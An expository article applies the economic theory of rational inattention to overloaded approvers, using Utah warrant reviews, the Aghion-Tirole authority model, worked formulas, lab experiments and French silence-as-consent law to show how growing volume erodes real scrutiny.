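# Rational inattention and the approval of more proposals than anyone can examine

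## What does it mean to approve proposals nobody has time to read?

In law, business and government, many actions need the consent of someone who did not plan them. A police officer who wants to search a house must ask a judge for a warrant, and a company's managers must take a large contract to the board. The proposer is the person, organisation or AI system that makes a proposal. The approver is the person or body that must agree to it or can block it. This check is useful to the extent that the approver can tell good proposals from bad ones, which takes time. The economic theory of rational inattention holds that people choose how much to learn before deciding, weighing the benefit of a better decision against the time and attention this takes.

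In the US state of Utah, an officer applies for a search warrant by filling in an electronic template with the facts that justify the search, and the system alerts the judge on call. The judge opens the affidavit, the officer's sworn statement, and decides whether it shows probable cause. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) described one judge approving a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up. During the same shift, the judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail. In *Unwarranted Warrants*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed the timestamps of about 33,500 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Half of the reviews took three minutes and three seconds or less, and roughly one in ten took no more than a minute. Applications grew from about 27 a day in 2017 to about 37 a day in 2019, partly, the researchers suspect, because the electronic system had made applying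 easier.

Suppose an approver spends 40 hours a week only on proposals. If 50 arrive, the approver can spend 48 minutes on each, but if 5,000 arrive, that falls to 29 seconds. Adults read English nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a meta-analysis that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite. At that speed, the approver could read about 11,000 words in 48 minutes and about 115 in 29 seconds, with no time to think, ask a question or write down a reason. The 40 hours are the approver's attention budget, the fixed total time available for all the proposals in a period.

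The economist Herbert Simon described this scarcity in a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He compared information to rabbits. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce because rabbits eat it, and information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. When a proposer writes one more page, the approver has to read it. *Rational Inattention*, a 2021 review of the economic literature by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, opens with Simon's remark about attention and treats the theory as a way of making it exact.

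As proposals multiply and attention does not, does the right to say no still do any work?

### Defaults and errors

Part of the answer depends on the default, which is what happens to a proposal if the approver does nothing, or does as little as possible. These can lead to different outcomes. If a Utah judge never opens the queue, the police get no warrant. But if the judge must clear the queue, approving is easier, because the system has already filled in most of the warrant, while a refusal requires a reason. Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, against 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that one would expect the reverse from legal theory, because a judge can refuse as soon as one required element is missing but must check every element before approving. They read the gap as a sign that judges start out expecting to approve. Some of the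 gap may be the time judges spend writing the reason for a denial, which is included in the measured time.

An approver can make two kinds of error: letting a bad proposal through, or refusing a good one. These errors usually harm different people. If police propose to search a home, wrongly approving the search harms the person who lives there, while wrongly refusing it may let evidence disappear. Two measures help distinguish the errors. The approval rate is the share of all proposals approved, and the detection rate is the share of bad proposals stopped. Organisations usually know their approval rate but seldom know their detection rate, because a bad proposal that nobody noticed looks like a good one in the files.

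### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The distinction closely fits the overloaded approver. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, the board over the executives, and the executives over their divisions, yet each may routinely accept what the level below proposes.

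In Aghion and Tirole's model, what separates the two is information. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at the outset, and some of them would do serious harm. With probability E the superior learns what each project is worth; with probability e the subordinate does. Either can improve the odds by working harder, at a rising cost. An informed superior picks her own favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, which on average is worth αB to her. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because the alternatives are to do nothing or to pick blindly. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can therefore expect

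E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6 and the subordinate is informed 80% of the time. A superior who is informed half the time makes half of the choices herself, the subordinate in effect makes 40%, and in the remaining 10% nothing happens. Her expected payoff is 74. If other work reduces her chance of being informed to 5% and the subordinate works as hard as before, he in effect makes 76% of the choices and her payoff falls to about 51. She still has the right to overrule him, but she rarely has the information to judge when she should.

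Aghion and Tirole then give the superior many subordinates and make the burden of her effort depend on the total she spends on all of them. If the subordinates' behaviour stays the same, her best total does not grow with their number, so twice as many subordinates means half the attention for each. The arithmetic above assumed a fixed 40-hour week, but in the model her own choice leads to something very like it, because each further hour is more burdensome than the last.

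They see some benefit in this as well as a loss. A subordinate who expects the superior to overrule him less often has more reason to look for good projects, so in their model the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded. The argument fits a firm that wants ideas from its divisions better than it fits search warrants, where much of the harm from a bad proposal falls on someone other than the judge or the officer.

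The rubber stamp also depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote to the paper, that the uninformed superior would rather have the subordinate's favourite project than no project. If one of the projects he might favour would instead lose her money, and he can prove which one it is, she can withhold approval until he has ruled that project out. Even an approver who has read nothing independently can therefore use the right to refuse to put the burden of proof on the proposer.

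British data protection law now contains a similar distinction, treating a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". In its guidance *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data regulator, asks whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to alter the result before it takes effect. The regulator looked at employers who use software to score job applicants, most of whom believed that their hiring managers were making the decisions. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score studies the candidates marked green, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that the software made the decisions on the reds, although a person clicked the button. The software had proposed rejecting these candidates, so approving proposals without examining them can also mean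 turning applicants down.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate is compatible with very different kinds of review, though critics of an approval process often begin with it. In Utah, judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, and over 93% at the first submission. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are bad. An approver who reads everything and refuses exactly those 20 has an approval rate of 98% and a detection rate of 100%. An approver who refuses 20 proposals at random has the same approval rate, but can expect to stop fewer than one of the bad ones, a detection rate of 2%. Blind approval, which means approving without learning anything about the particular proposal, gives an approval rate of 100%, and 980 of the 1,000 decisions are still right.

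The proposals may simply be good, since officers know what judges require and have every reason to write affidavits that meet the standard. Proposers may also hold back or repair weak proposals before anyone counts them. Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made this point in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The court rules on government requests for secret surveillance, and press reports often cited its approval rate of over 99%, which covered only final applications. The government normally sends a draft a week ahead, a staff lawyer examines it and raises problems by telephone, and the judge gives a preliminary view. The government can then amend the application or drop it. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

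This is a court's account of its own work, and Walton conceded that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgment call. Still, it shows how a veto can affect proposals without appearing in the statistics. Aghion and Tirole likewise warn against measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, because a subordinate who knows that a project will fail does not propose it. That restraint presumably depends on proposers believing that somebody reads their proposals. If approvers stopped reading, the approval rate might hardly change at first, and it could stay just as high even after proposers noticed and began submitting weaker work.

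### Three tests of real scrutiny

Better evidence comes from how approvers behave when something about the proposals or the time changes. For example, an approver who reads the documents should spend more time on longer ones. "You'd expect to see a positive correlation", Miguel de Figueiredo told UConn Today for *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026). Among approved Utah warrants, the correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Standard passages might have hidden a relationship, so de Figueiredo and colleagues used an algorithm to isolate the factual part of each affidavit. The correlation was then 0.066.

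These numbers probably make the judges look somewhat less attentive than they are. Review time is measured from when a judge opens the file, so an affidavit left open over lunch counts as a long review, and a few such cases can hide a real relationship between length and review time. When the researchers controlled for other features of the warrants and judges, length did have a statistically significant link with time. There is also no agreed standard for how long a review should take. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, about four minutes at ordinary reading speed, but the median factual section had only 465, which a judge could read in two. Members of the Utah judiciary have disputed the study's conclusions, as KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported. The fastest tenth of approvals are harder to reconcile with careful reading, because they took less than 57 seconds, including the clicks.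 The share of such quick reviews barely changed when the researchers looked only at first submissions. But the judges were not uniformly rubber-stamping warrants, since in one district the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the quickest.

To measure the detection rate directly, someone can plant proposals known to be bad and count how many the approver stops. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that human review of AI decisions is meaningful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance this way. GAO (2025) reported that the marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants it submitted in October 2024. For 2025, according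 to Healthcare Dive, GAO invented 20 people, and 19 of them obtained coverage. In September, 18 were still covered, with subsidies of about $10,000 a month.

One refusal in 20 is a detection rate of 5%, though GAO warns that its results are illustrative and cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled. The results do not measure how many real applicants cheat. Because GAO tested a whole system of controls, they also cannot show whether a hurried person or a badly designed check let the applications through. And a planted item tests only for the kind of fault its designer thought of.

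Another test is to give approvers less time. If they were using the lost minutes to find grounds for refusal, approvals should rise. US patent examiners get less time per application when they are promoted, so researchers can compare the same examiner before and after. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, found that such promotions were associated with less scrutiny and more grants. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which complicates the comparison, and some of the additional grants could be good patents that the examiner would earlier have refused by mistake. If an approver has already stopped reading, cutting the time further would change nothing, and the steady approval rate could be mistaken for diligence, although planted items would quickly expose the lack of reading.

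## How would a rational approver divide attention among many proposals?

An approver who cannot read everything chooses what to read and how closely. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed that the best choice can be calculated. His theory of rational inattention starts from the observation that people can have information available without having taken it in, so they must pick the questions they want answered. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, Sims combined this idea with a measure of how much people learn from the answers, which he took from the mathematics of communication.

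Real approvers don't do this calculation. Maćkowiak and colleagues call the theory an "as-if model" and expect it to work best when someone makes the same kind of decision many times and learns which details matter. Their example is a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day, and a duty judge with a queue of warrants is in much the same position. They expect the theory to work less well for quick, unfamiliar decisions.

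### The price of attention

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over all of them. It is zero when the person is sure of the outcome and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Suppose 95% of proposals are good and 5% are bad. The approver does not know which are which, but "good" is a fairly safe guess for any one of them, so the entropy is only 0.20 nats per proposal.

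Reading reduces it. Suppose that a quick look leaves the approver either reassured, with the chance that the proposal is bad down from 5% to 0.3%, or suspicious, with the chance up to 40%. Reassurance is much the more common result. On average about 0.10 nats of uncertainty remain, so the look has supplied the other 0.10. Information theorists call this expected fall in entropy mutual information. The attention cost, λ, is the price of one nat, in the same units as the value of the decision. It is higher for a tired approver or a badly written file. A rationally inattentive approver chooses the kind of reading that maximises

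expected value of the decisions − λ × mutual information.

In this version of the theory, the approver can ask any question and get an answer as reliable as they choose, with every nat of information taking the same amount of attention. This assumption is generous, and it suits an approver with a well-organised file or a knowledgeable assistant better than one who has to find a single clause in a long contract.

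### The formula for approving and refusing

Let v be what approving a proposal is worth to the approver, and let refusing be worth 0. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the best strategy then approves a proposal of value v with probability

P(approve | v) = P·e^(v/λ) / (P·e^(v/λ) + 1 − P),

where P is the overall approval rate. The formula is easier to follow as odds. The approver's general odds of approving are P to 1 − P, and for a particular proposal they are multiplied by e^(v/λ). If attention is cheap, this factor is huge for good proposals and tiny for bad ones, and the approver makes few mistakes. If attention is expensive, the factor is close to 1 whatever the proposal contains.

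Maćkowiak and colleagues apply the formula to an employer who must hire or reject an applicant. The employer rarely rejects an outstanding applicant or hires a disastrous one, but often gets borderline cases wrong, where a mistake does little harm. Because only two actions are possible, the employer needs to learn only whether the applicant is probably good enough to hire, and doesn't try to find out exactly how good each applicant is.

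The approver also chooses P, by maximising the average of ln(P·e^(v/λ) + 1 − P) over the proposals that might arrive. In the pile above, let a good proposal be worth +1 and a bad one −10. Approving everything unread is then worth 0.95 − 0.50, or 0.45 per proposal, and perfect knowledge would raise this to 0.95. The best approval rate works out as

P = 0.95 / (1 − e^(−10/λ)) − 0.05 / (e^(1/λ) − 1),

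so long as the result lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 2 it is 0.88, which means general odds of about 7.3 to 1 in favour. For a bad proposal the approver multiplies these by e^(−5), roughly 1/148, and the odds drop to about 1 to 20. The approver therefore lets through about 5% of the bad proposals and stops the other 95%.

| Attention cost (λ) | Approval rate | Detection rate | Good proposals refused | Nats per proposal |
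|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 8% | 0.101 |
| 5 | 87% | 52% | 11% | 0.024 |
| 8 | 96% | 14% | 4% | 0.0037 |
| above about 9.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first row is the quick look described earlier. The approver uses half the information needed for complete knowledge and still catches nearly all the bad proposals, because the approver saves attention by refusing some good ones, which loses only 1 each time.

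From the first row to the second, the detection rate falls by almost half, but the approval rate changes by only one percentage point. At λ = 8 the approver approves 96% of proposals, while a fully informed approver would approve 95%. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would see little wrong, even though six out of seven bad proposals are approved.

The chance that a bad proposal is approved also depends on what the approver expects of its proposer. With λ still at 5, that chance is 16% if 10% of the proposer's work is usually bad, and 48% if 5% is. At 2% it is 100%, because examining the proposal is no longer worth the attention. In the hiring example, an employer who thinks well of a group likewise gives each member somewhat more credit than the group's record justifies. This makes mistaken expectations more damaging. At λ = 5, an approver who believes that 2% of proposals are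 bad when 5% are will stop none of the bad ones, while a correctly informed approver would stop about half.

### When it pays to approve unread

Lindbeck and Weibull (2017), in *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation*, work out when studying a proposal stops being worthwhile. Their approver is an investor who may study a project before deciding whether to fund it. They call conditions "normal" if the investor does best by studying the project and deciding based on the findings, "sweet" if the investor does best by funding it without studying it, and "sour" if the investor does best by rejecting it without studying it.

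Blind approval, the sweet case, is optimal when

E[e^(−v/λ)] ≤ 1,

where E means the average over all the proposals that might arrive. The condition comes from asking whether an approver who now approves everything would gain by starting to refuse a few proposals on suspicion. Good proposals contribute less than 1 to the average and bad ones more than 1, with a weight that grows exponentially with the harm they do.

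Lindbeck and Weibull illustrate the regimes with a project that either doubles the investor's money or loses all of it. If a nat of information costs half the sum invested, the investor studies the project as long as its chance of success is between about 12% and 88%. Above 88%, the investor puts money into the project without studying it, despite the remaining risk of losing everything, because finding out more would cost more than it saved.

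In the pile of good and bad proposals, reading stops being worthwhile at λ ≈ 9.3. Learning everything about one proposal would then take attention worth 0.20 × 9.3, or about 1.8, and would improve the decision by only 0.5 on average. Partial readings take less attention, but they don't improve the decision enough to justify it either.

The threshold depends heavily on how the harm is distributed. Suppose bad proposals are ten times rarer and ten times worse, so that 0.5% of proposals are bad and each causes a loss of 100. The expected loss from approving everything is the same, but the approver now keeps reading until λ reaches about 81. This is somewhat reassuring about rare disasters, provided the approver knows they are possible and can look for them specifically.

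The value v is what approval is worth to the approver, so it may leave out harm to other people, such as the occupants of a searched house. If the approver in the example felt the whole benefit of a good proposal but only a tenth of the harm from a bad one, the value of approving a bad proposal would change from −10 to −1, and blind approval would become optimal at λ ≈ 0.34 instead of 9.3. Such an approver can be rational and still do almost nothing for the people the check should protect.

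Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that sweet conditions may help explain periods of uncritical investment, which they call "individually rational exuberance". Investors who do not examine proposals learn that conditions have changed only after a considerable delay, once they have put their money in. The same would hold for approvers of warrants or contracts. They decide not to read because of what they believe about how good proposals usually are, and once they stop reading, they have few ways to notice that the belief is out of date.

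### A fixed budget and a growing pile

So far the approver could use as much attention as seemed worthwhile, with each nat of information reducing the payoff by a constant λ. An approver with a 40-hour week instead has a fixed limit on attention, like the limit on information in Sims's 2003 paper. Under a fixed limit, λ becomes the value of one more nat to the approver, so it rises as the pile of proposals grows.

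Suppose the approver has a budget of 10 nats, enough to identify every bad proposal in a pile of 50. Dividing the budget by the nats per proposal in the earlier table gives the pile size at which each λ applies.

| Proposals | Implied λ | Bad proposals stopped | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 7 |
| about 420 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 42 |
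| about 2,700 | 8 | 19 | 115 | 99 |

From the first row to the last, the number of proposals grows 27-fold and the number of bad approvals grows about 500-fold. The approver also stops more bad proposals, but 10 nats can stop only about 22 on average, however many proposals arrive. Near that ceiling, doubling the number of proposals halves the detection rate. The implied λ approaches 9.3 but never reaches it, so approval becomes the default gradually, with no point at which the approver gives up.

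In the last row the approver refuses about 118 proposals, only 19 of which are bad. This is still sensible because a bad proposal does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, so it is worth refusing any proposal with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being bad. Spreading the 10 nats thinly over all the proposals adds about 86 to the total value of the decisions. If the approver instead used them to examine 50 proposals fully and approved the rest unread, the gain would be about 25.

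This advantage of skimming comes from how the theory defines the cost of information. The cost is proportional to mutual information and is usually called the Shannon cost, after the mathematician Claude Shannon. It depends only on what an approver learns from a file and leaves out the effort of opening it. But an approver can hardly learn four-thousandths of a nat about a contract without opening it, finding the relevant page and remembering what the company does. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat an example of Sims's in which a prospector who wants to know whether there is oil under a field has to drill a test well and can't get a vaguer answer for less money.

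Suppose opening a file uses 0.1 of the approver's 10 units of attention before the approver has learned anything. The best plan is now to open about 50 files, read each about as closely as at λ = 2, and approve the rest unread. That number stays the same whether the pile holds 100 proposals or 2,700. The detection rate is about 48% for 100 proposals, 11% for 420 and under 2% for 2,700. When opening a file used no attention, the rates were 95%, 52% and 14%.

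So if starting on each file takes even a modest effort, overload sets in much sooner and takes a different form. The approver reads some files properly and ignores the rest, rather than skimming them all. If the proposals look alike from outside, chance determines which ones are read. The average time per file could be the same in both cases.

### Unequal stakes

Proposals usually differ in ways an approver can see before examining them. A board can see that one contract is for office plants and another for a new factory, and it would be odd to give them equal time. The theory has a simple answer for such cases if the approver's task is to estimate what each proposal is worth. It assumes that the possible values of each proposal follow a bell curve, that the proposals are independent of one another, and that the approver's loss is the square of the error in the estimate. The variance of a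 proposal's value is then the expected loss from estimating that value without examining the proposal.

For a single uncertain quantity of this kind, Maćkowiak and colleagues derive the fraction of the variance that a rational person removes. With the stakes set to 1, this fraction is 1 − λ/(2 × variance), or zero if that is negative. The approver therefore ignores anything whose variance is already λ/2 or less, and reduces the variance of everything else to λ/2.

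Information theorists call this pattern reverse water-filling. One can picture the proposals as columns, each as tall as its variance, with a horizontal line drawn across them. Reading cuts every column taller than the line down to the line and leaves the shorter columns alone. Cutting a column from variance s to level D uses ½ ln(s/D) nats of the budget, and the approver lowers the line until the budget runs out.

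Take 20 proposals, of which two have a variance of 16 and 18 have a variance of 1, and again a budget of 10 nats. The level D must satisfy

2 × ½ ln(16/D) + 18 × ½ ln(1/D) = 10,

which gives D ≈ 0.49. The approver examines everything, the two important proposals most closely. With 100 proposals in the same proportions the level rises to about 2.2, and the 90 ordinary ones now lie below it. They dropped out when the pile passed about 72. The approver gives all 10 nats to the ten important proposals and still reduces their variance from 16 to 2.2. With 1,000 proposals the level is about 13. Nine hundred of them get no attention, and the hundred important ones get so little each that most of the uncertainty remains.

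An overloaded approver in this model first stops reading the proposals with the smallest variances, which is roughly what a sensible person would want. But the approver must judge the variances before reading anything, and the order is only as good as that judgment. A proposal with a dull title and a dangerous clause would go unread. A very large proposal whose outcome everybody can predict needs little reading, because the variance reflects what the approver does not know, which need not depend on the sum involved.

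### How people behave in experiments

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students at New York University and Columbia. Each student saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoff depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could be right every time by counting the balls, but very few did. The others made mistakes because they were unwilling to spend the effort, which is the kind of mistake the theory describes.

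The first experiment tested whether attention responds to the options on offer. Twenty-eight students had to work out whether 49 or 51 balls were red, each equally likely. Option A paid a safe 50 points. Option B paid a little more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. Looking closely could gain the students little, and when there were 51 red balls they chose B only 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added option C, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. Although B's payoffs were unchanged, students now chose it 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls. If their attention were fixed, adding an option could not have made them choose B more often. C gave them a reason to look closely, and by looking they found out when B was better.

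In a second experiment, 52 students were offered between 5 and 95 points for a correct answer, with each point worth a one-percentage-point chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. For 81% of the students, Dean and Neligh found no significant departure from the general theory, in which people weigh better decisions against a cost of attention of any form. The rise in accuracy is also evidence against a fixed limit on what people can learn from each task. The experiment does not rule out a limit shared among many tasks, such as the hours in a working week, because the students did not have to save attention on one screen for the next.

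The Shannon cost did much worse. It implies that the log odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the reward. A person who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should therefore make fewer than one mistake in 100,000 for 95 points, but the students were wrong a quarter of the time. Averaging across people with different attention costs can make accuracy seem less responsive to rewards than it is for any individual, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly too slowly for the Shannon formula, and in 8 it rose too fast. If approvers are similar, raising their stakes, for example by making them liable for bad approvals, would improve their reading less than the formula implies.

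The third experiment comes closest to the approver's situation, because in most rounds one answer was right more often than the other. Fifty-four students had to tell 47 red balls from 53, for $10. Each student faced four sets of rounds, in which the first answer was right 50%, 60%, 75% or 85% of the time. In the 50% set, students wrongly gave the first answer in 29% of the rounds where the second was correct. In the 85% set, that error rate was 51%. Students in the 85% set also sometimes gave the second answer when the first was correct, and overall they did about as well as if they had always given the first answer without looking.

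This experiment also directly tests blind approval. The Shannon theory uses each student's accuracy in the equal rounds to predict how common the usual answer must become before that student stops looking. Of the students predicted to stop, 27% to 35% gave the usual answer every time, compared with 0% to 13% of those predicted to keep looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the students predicted to stop still sometimes chose the other answer. The threshold at λ ≈ 9.3 in the worked example is probably much less sharp in practice.

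The last experiment exposed a different weakness in the Shannon cost, which implies that mistakes depend on what is at stake and not on how similar two things look. People should therefore be able to tell 51 red balls from 50 as easily as they tell 60 from 50, but the 23 students made more mistakes when the number was close to 50. An earlier draft, Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2017), includes a version with letters. Students had to find the letter that appeared most often in a grid and report whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. Letters close to N were no harder than distant ones, and the Shannon prediction held fairly well.

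The result with the balls is the more worrying of the two for approvers. In the approve-or-refuse formula, a proposal worth −10 is equally easy to catch whether its fault is in the first line or in an appendix. But a bad proposal that closely resembles a good one is more like 51 balls against 50, so the detection rates in the worked example are probably too high for it. The published version, Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), keeps both main conclusions, that people adjust their attention to incentives as the general theory predicts, and that they don't do so in the way a cost proportional to Shannon entropy would require. A more flexible cost, under which some things are harder to tell apart than others, fits the data best.

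Whether an approver should skim many files or read a few depends on whether attention has a fixed starting cost, and people seem to differ in this. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, asked 81 people to judge how many dots, from 38 to 42, were on a screen. Each person did this 100 times, for rewards from 1 to 100 points. Someone with a fixed cost should guess when the reward is below a certain level and make a real effort above it, while someone with an entropy-type cost should improve smoothly as the reward rises. Over 85% of participants behaved in a way consistent with some cost of attention, but only a little more than half did detectably better when the reward was higher. Of those who did, about two-thirds fitted an entropy-type cost best and about a quarter a fixed cost.

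These are the costs of looking at dots on a screen. A patent file or a 40-page contract surely takes more effort to start on, so a larger share of approvers may well face a fixed cost. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a convenient benchmark and point out that many of the theory's broad conclusions do not depend on it. The main result here does not depend on it either. As long as closer reading takes more attention, a larger pile on the same budget means that a larger share of bad proposals goes through. The figures of 95%, 52% and 14% do depend on the Shannon cost, and so does the advice to skim everything.

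Other researchers have questioned whether people manage their attention rationally. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, measured how much people would pay to make a demanding task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was too small for someone who correctly judged how much effort attention took them. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this. An approver with the same bias would spend too little on clearer summaries or other help as the stakes rose.

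The closest evidence on dividing a shared budget of attention comes from chess, where a player must spread a fixed amount of time over all the moves in a game. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online moves to compare the benefit of a little more thought on the current move with the loss to later ones. Highly skilled players balanced the two, as the theory requires, while weaker players spent too long on individual moves. Having less time also led players away from the rational pattern. If approvers resemble these players, overload leaves them with less attention for each proposal and also makes them divide it less well.

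## When does overload end in approval, and when in refusal or delay?

The approver in the worked example approved everything unread because 95% of the proposals were good. Suppose only 85% are. A good proposal is still worth +1 and a bad one −10, so approving a proposal unread is now worth 0.85 − 1.50, or −0.65, on average, while refusing it is worth 0. An approver who can't read any of the proposals should refuse them all.

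This is the "sour" case of Lindbeck and Weibull. Blind refusal, which means refusing without learning anything about the particular proposal, is optimal when

E[e^(v/λ)] ≤ 1.

The condition for blind refusal is the same as for blind approval, but with the sign of v reversed. When 85% of proposals are good, it holds above λ ≈ 8.9. Below that, the approver reads a little and approves only the proposals that then look safe enough.

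| Attention cost (λ) | Approval rate | Detection rate | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 99% | 27% |
| 5 | 31% | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| above about 8.9 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A fully informed approver would approve 85%. The detection rate barely changes as attention gets scarcer, and it is perfect once the approver stops reading altogether. So a high detection rate alone proves as little as a high approval rate. The last column shows the damage from overload, which now falls on good proposals that nobody had time to recognise.

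### The average quality of proposals

Approving a proposal unread has an expected value of zero when 10/11 of the pile, about 91%, is good. Near this share, the approver keeps reading even at high values of λ, because approving or refusing without reading would be a poor guess. If 90% of proposals are good, the approver refuses everything only above λ ≈ 51. If 92% are good, the approver approves everything only above λ ≈ 40. Above both thresholds, raising the share of good proposals from 90% to 92% therefore raises the approval rate from 0% to 100%.

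The break-even share of good proposals depends on how much harm a bad proposal does compared with the benefit of a good one. It is 50% if the two are equal and 99% if the harm is a hundred times larger. Refusing proposals unread can therefore be the best choice even when nearly all of them are good.

Voters near the end of a long ballot are in a similar position, and they lean towards "no". In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who saw the same contest earlier or later, since the number of local issues differed from ballot to ballot. The contest's content therefore cannot explain differences between these voters. The more decisions they had already faced, the more they abstained or relied on shortcuts, such as choosing the status quo or the first-listed candidate. An earlier version, *The effects of choice context on decision-making*,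 used precinct results from San Diego County. Moving a proposition ten places down the ballot raised the "no" vote by 1.3 percentage points and abstentions by 0.7.

These effects are small, but some propositions fail narrowly. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, there would have been 8% fewer abstentions, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. Fatigued voters may vote "no" even if they don't think most propositions are bad, because they may prefer a law they have lived with to one they have not studied. Abstaining differs from voting "no" where a proposition needs only a majority of the votes cast, because a blank leaves the decision to the other voters.

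### What happens if nobody answers

An approver can also leave a proposal waiting. If there is no deadline, overload ends in delay, and the delay keeps growing. An office that can examine 100 requests a week but receives 120 has a backlog of more than 1,000 after a year, and a new request then waits over ten weeks.

Now suppose the law treats two months of silence as an answer. After about ten months the office starts to miss the deadline, and from then on it fails to reach 20 requests a week, a sixth of those it receives. These are accepted or refused unread, depending on which answer silence counts as. As long as the office works in order of arrival, a request's quality doesn't affect whether it is one of the 20. The office could reach every request in time by spending a sixth less time on each, but then it would examine all of them less well.

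France has tried treating administrative silence as approval and as refusal. Silence meant refusal from 1864, first for appeals to ministers and later more generally. Desprairies explains in *O silencio positivo no dereito francés* that this rule was meant to stop officials from avoiding the courts by never taking a position. It gave applicants a refusal they could challenge, which delay alone did not.

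A law of November 2013 reversed the rule, so that two months of silence now mean acceptance. It took effect for the state in 2014 and for local authorities and social security bodies a year later. Two senators, Portelli and Sueur (2015), reviewed the law in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* and found that silence now meant acceptance in 1,200 state procedures, up from 400 before the reform. The period was longer than two months in 470 of the 1,200. Silence still meant refusal in another 2,400 procedures, so the exceptions outnumbered those that followed the new rule.

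Of those exceptions, 1,800 came from the law itself, which rules out acceptance by silence where it would endanger, for example, national security, public order or constitutional rights. An applicant in France cannot get a gunsmith's licence or refugee status just because an official was slow to reply. The law also excludes most requests for money. The government added 600 more exceptions by decree, partly for reasons of "good administration", a phrase Portelli told the Senate's law committee was vague. These exceptions include registering a boat and adapting a course for a disabled student.

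Many of the exceptions are what the break-even calculation would suggest, because an unread request should be refused when one wrong approval could do great harm. The exception for the disabled student's request is harder to explain, unless its purpose was to protect the office from its backlog.

Portelli and Sueur credit the reform with faster replies, because officials must answer in time to prevent an unwise or even illegal acceptance. Under such a deadline, an approver attends first to the request about to expire, whatever is at stake in it. The senators' figures count procedures, not individual requests, so they cannot be used to work out how many requests were approved by silence or how many of those should have been refused. The wording of the rule implies that an overloaded French office approves requests unread, but the review does not measure how often this happens.

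By 2016, Desprairies counted 69 decrees under the reform, 59 of them on exceptions or different time limits. Germany, Italy and Spain have comparable rules, encouraged by a 2006 EU directive on services. Some British statutory instruments and many notified mergers also go ahead unless somebody objects in time. The French argument about staffing has continued. The Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du mardi 29 avril 2025* (2025) records a debate on an article that would favour acceptance by silence and limit the administration's power to make exceptions from 2027. One deputy, Laurent Croizier, wanted it to start sooner. The sponsors of an amendment objected that the state cannot cut the number of officials, give the rest more to do in less time and then treat their silence as consent. They asked for a report on how many staff the administration would need to apply the rule without examining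 requests less carefully.

### Which answer takes more work

Most approvers have to reply, and one reply often takes longer than the other. French officials must give reasons for an unfavourable decision about an individual, and US patent examiners must give reasons for a rejection. In Utah, the judges' denials took more than twice as long as their approvals.

To include this effort in the worked example, suppose again that 85% of the proposals are good, and that writing a refusal takes extra work equal to the value of a good proposal, which is 1. Compared with refusing, approving a good proposal is now worth 2 and approving a bad one −9. The average value of approving a proposal unread rises from −0.65 to +0.35, and above λ ≈ 24 the approver approves everything unread. If each refusal takes more than 0.65 in extra work, an approver who reads nothing will approve everything instead of refusing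 everything.

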